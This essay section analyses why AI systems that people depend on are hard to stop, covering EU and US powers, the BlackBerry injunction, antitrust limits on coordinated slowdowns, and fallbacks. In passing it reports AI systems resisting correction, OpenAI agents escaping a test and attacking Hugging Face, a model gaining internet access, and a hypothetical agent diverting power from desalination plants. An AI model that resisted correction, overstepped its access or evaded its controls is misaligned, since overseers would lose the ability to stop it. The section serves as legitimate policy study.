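On November 3, 2026, US voters opposed data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

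Vested interests evidently don't always win, but blocking construction is much easier than withdrawing a service in use. One reason is that nobody relies on a data center before it is built. A builder also usually needs permission, so a town can prevent construction by withholding it, while stopping a running service requires somebody to act. Towns have authority over land but not over ChatGPT. Voters who reject a data center give up some tax revenue and a few jobs, but they can go on using AI that runs somewhere else. People who lose a service they work with feel the loss the same day. Someone could sensibly vote against the data center and still be furious if the government took away the chatbot.

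If enough places vote to refuse data centers, dependence on AI could grow more slowly, because AI companies would have less computing power to sell. If only some refuse, developers will build elsewhere. The complaints were mostly about local issues, so these votes are weak evidence about whether the same voters would support a shutdown for safety reasons.

### What regulators can order

The European Commission has the clearest public power over AI models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever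 is higher.

The Commission's power is unusual. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. Of those seven, only the Commission's power applied to the general-purpose models on which other products run.

The EU's AI Act mainly controls what a company may offer on the market. It requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it. The organization using the system must suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Providers get up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, or ten if somebody has died, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. An order also can't reach downloaded copies. The Act allows the Commission to restrict a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", so a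 provider could oppose a restriction by arguing that hospitals and banks can't do without the model.

In the United States, no AI-specific law lets an official halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the secretary of homeland security that power, but Congress has not passed it.

The government has also used export controls to stop a public AI service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after somebody demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites a report that it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. But Fable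 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models.

Safety regulators with established powers can stop the use of something people depend on. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before investigators had found the cause. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after approving new software and pilot training. Airlines lost money during the grounding, but they had other aircraft to fly.

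A stop aimed at a whole industry is harder to defend than one aimed at a single company. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order, partly because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that this had not defied the judge. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt. A government that halted every advanced AI model because one had failed would face the same objection, unless it could show that the others shared the fault.

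### How dependence counts in court

Where no agency has the power to order a stop, somebody has to ask a court for an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the traditional test for a permanent one. The party asking for it has to show four things:

- it has suffered an injury that nothing can fully repair;
- other legal remedies, such as money, are inadequate;
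- the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an order;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

Dependence counts against a stop under the last two. If two AI systems do equal harm, the one with more users is harder to stop, because stopping it hurts more people. This is defensible, since the stopping condition from the economics of lock-in also subtracts a system's benefits from its harm. But it rewards a company for becoming indispensable. Courts sometimes give little weight to hardship that a defendant brought on itself, but they can't discount the hardship of the hospitals that bought its product on the same grounds.

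*NTP v. Research In Motion* shows what happens when the government is among the dependent users. Research In Motion (RIM) ran the BlackBerry wireless email service. NTP, a company that held patents and made no products, sued it in 2001. The following year a jury found that RIM had willfully infringed the patents. The court ordered RIM to stop infringing but suspended the order during its appeal. By the end of the appeal, BlackBerry had grown from 300,000 users to 4 million, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Blackberry Lawsuit Leads to Big Bucks for Small-Time Company*. The delay was fair to RIM, which might have won, but it meant a shutdown would affect about 13 times as many people.

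In November 2005, with the injunction likely to return, the Justice Department intervened. *BlackBerry®* (Diaz, 2005) reports that between 50,000 and 200,000 federal employees used the service, and that RIM had no simple way to identify them. The department asked for at least 90 days to compile a list. By February it had named 138 agencies that needed an exemption, including the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, according to JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown* (2006).

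Federal law already protected the government's own use from a patent injunction, and NTP had offered to exempt emergency workers too. But the department argued that it might be technically impossible to keep officials connected while cutting off everyone else, as the lawyer Peter Pizzi explained in the New York Law Journal in March 2006. At most one user in twenty worked for the federal government, but protecting their access might have meant keeping the service running for everyone. In 2026, Anthropic also couldn't separate the users it had to cut off from the rest, but in that case everyone lost access.

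RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, had helped create its ally in government by giving away thousands of handsets to members of Congress and other government users in the late 1990s. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025. The AI companies had ordinary commercial reasons, but officials who use a product every day will find it harder to order a shutdown.

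RIM also gave the court about twenty statements from organizations that expected serious trouble from a shutdown, and cited a study that estimated it could cost $25 billion. NTP replied that commercial users could find another service within 30 days, and that RIM was publicly promising a "work-around" that would keep BlackBerry running without using the patented technology. RIM had reason to make a shutdown sound disastrous to the judge and manageable to its customers, so the $25 billion estimate is not reliable. A court deciding whether to stop an AI system would probably also hear forecasts shaped by the parties' interests.

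The judge, James Spencer, seemed unimpressed. He refused the government a separate hearing on how a shutdown would affect it, Nobel (2006) reported. Three days later he hinted that he would grant the injunction, according to Pinsent Masons' *BlackBerry dispute settles for $612.5 million*. Pizzi expected some order, though perhaps only against future sales. RIM settled for $612.5 million on March 3, 2006, so nobody knows how the judge would have ruled. The settlement was about thirteen times the $47 million in damages from the trial, and the number of users had grown by a similar factor.

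Dependence therefore didn't clearly defeat the injunction. It made a shutdown so costly that RIM preferred to pay, which ended the dispute because NTP wanted money. A settlement payment wouldn't make an unsafe AI model safe, and a judge who believed that a system threatened many lives would find that the public interest favored stopping it. The case is more worrying as evidence about governments, because the government was the one institution able to represent the whole public, and it went to court mainly to keep its own email.

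### Stopping an agent in several places

An order also has to reach whoever can carry it out. Perez argues that this is especially hard for AI agents, which work in many steps and use other software. A single task may involve several companies, and a stop at any one point is incomplete.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
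| Connections to tools and services | Organization using the agent | Other tools that the agent can try |
| The server running the agent's program | That organization or a cloud company | Copies of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and requests already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls cover only their purchase |
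| The power supply | Utility or data center | Messages, payments and other effects outside the data center |

Perez proposes that every company in control of one of these points be required to keep the ability to stop, and that the companies agree on a joint plan before an agent goes into use. A public authority could then order them to act in an emergency. Each order would name the activity to stop, expire unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting. This would clear up much of the confusion about who must do what, but it wouldn't replace the work the agent had been doing. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and the population has no other supply for days.

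Perez also studied what had stopped AI systems in 1,213 publicly reported incidents up to May 2026. In 972 of them (80 percent), nothing stopped the system. A stop was available but unused in 340 of these cases. In the other 632, a stop was possible but people lacked something they needed, usually legal or institutional authority (506 cases) and otherwise technology (126). In cases involving agents, technology was usually what was missing (30 of 35). Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and both are marginal. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept raising a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

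Dependence would show up in the 340 unused stops, but the study doesn't record whether people held back because they needed the system, failed to notice the harm or didn't care. The other figures are rough. Two AI models did most of the classifying and agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which accounts for much of the 506. Because the data end before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, they understate how far agents can now evade controls.

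### Competitors who agree to slow down

The ten firms in the earlier example would all gain by stopping together, but none would gain by stopping alone. AI companies that tried to arrange a joint stop among themselves could break competition law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies coordinate checkpoints for AI capabilities and admit outside evaluators. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

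Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

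The suit doesn't establish that the companies agreed to anything, or that such an agreement would be illegal. But competitors who jointly hold back a product often do it to raise prices, so courts have good reason to be suspicious, and the prospect of years in court could discourage even a sincere safety agreement. The plaintiffs were customers, which shows that people who rely on a product can sue to oppose a slowdown in its development without any lobbying by its maker.

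A law requiring every company to stop would avoid most of this problem, because a firm that obeys an order is not colluding. Without such a law, the government could still explain in advance which kinds of cooperation it will allow. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

A company can also pause by itself. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

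This stop worked by the ordinary standards of safety engineering, because OpenAI found a problem, halted the activity and changed its controls before resuming. But OpenAI halted only development, which delayed its own work by eleven days while customers could still use ChatGPT. A much longer pause would have hurt the company more, because its rivals were still working. The episode shows that a company can stop quickly when few people outside it depend on the activity. Switching off ChatGPT might technically be just as quick, but hundreds of millions of people would lose access to it.

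### Keeping correction affordable

Dependence makes a stop harder to order, so governments could try in advance to limit the disruption it would cause. The main proposals are tested fallbacks, several suppliers, portable data and shutdown drills.

**Tested fallbacks** are the only option here that would help much if every available model had the same fault. A law could require hospitals, utilities and banks to keep staff and procedures for doing essential work without AI, and to prove periodically that they can. If people work half as fast without AI, one AI-free day a month would reduce a year's output by about 2.4 percent. That is a large loss for a business with thin margins, but not for a service whose failure could kill people. The evidence that this would work is indirect. As Perez points out, airlines keep their own engineers who can question an aircraft manufacturer, so regulated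 industries can maintain expertise independent of their suppliers. But the studies of doctors don't show how much practice people need to keep a skill for decades.

Using several suppliers makes it faster to replace an AI model, but an organization has to connect, approve and test each model, and it may lose bulk discounts. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is fairly good evidence that having several suppliers helps, since the military had other companies' models to move to. The Cloudflare failure suggests a rule that only counted AI companies would be too weak. It should also cover the networks and cloud services those companies depend on.

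**Portable data** would let customers take their records, instructions and agent settings to a competitor. It is probably the cheapest of the four for society, because it mostly requires common formats. Suppliers would dislike it, because customers stay when leaving is difficult. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and from January 2027 it bans switching charges. Phone companies in many countries have to let departing customers keep their numbers, which removed one common reason to stay. Portability would help less with AI, because a customer that has moved its files may still have to rebuild its workflows, as happened at the Pentagon.

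Shutdown drills reveal missing skills and unnoticed dependencies while there is still time to fix them. Netflix deliberately switches off parts of its network, and it credited this practice for how briefly a 2015 failure at its cloud provider disrupted its service. Those drills tested whether other computers could take over, which is easier than testing whether people could. Each drill also disrupts work, and one in a power grid or an intensive care unit could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Starting with one department on a quiet day would be safer.

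Practice may also make people readier to use a stop they already have. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes nobody who passed pressed the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority began reminding riders about the buttons, and when a woman was caught in the same escalator in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents are very weak evidence, and experience in aviation is less encouraging. Pilots are trained and required to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3 percent of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

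Companies will tend to underinvest in all four measures, because each company pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to other people. Governments would therefore have to require these measures, at least for water, power, hospitals and payments. That should be easier than ordering a shutdown, because nobody loses a service, and smaller AI companies would gain from rules that help customers leave the largest ones. It would also be much easier early on, while there are still people who can do the work without AI.
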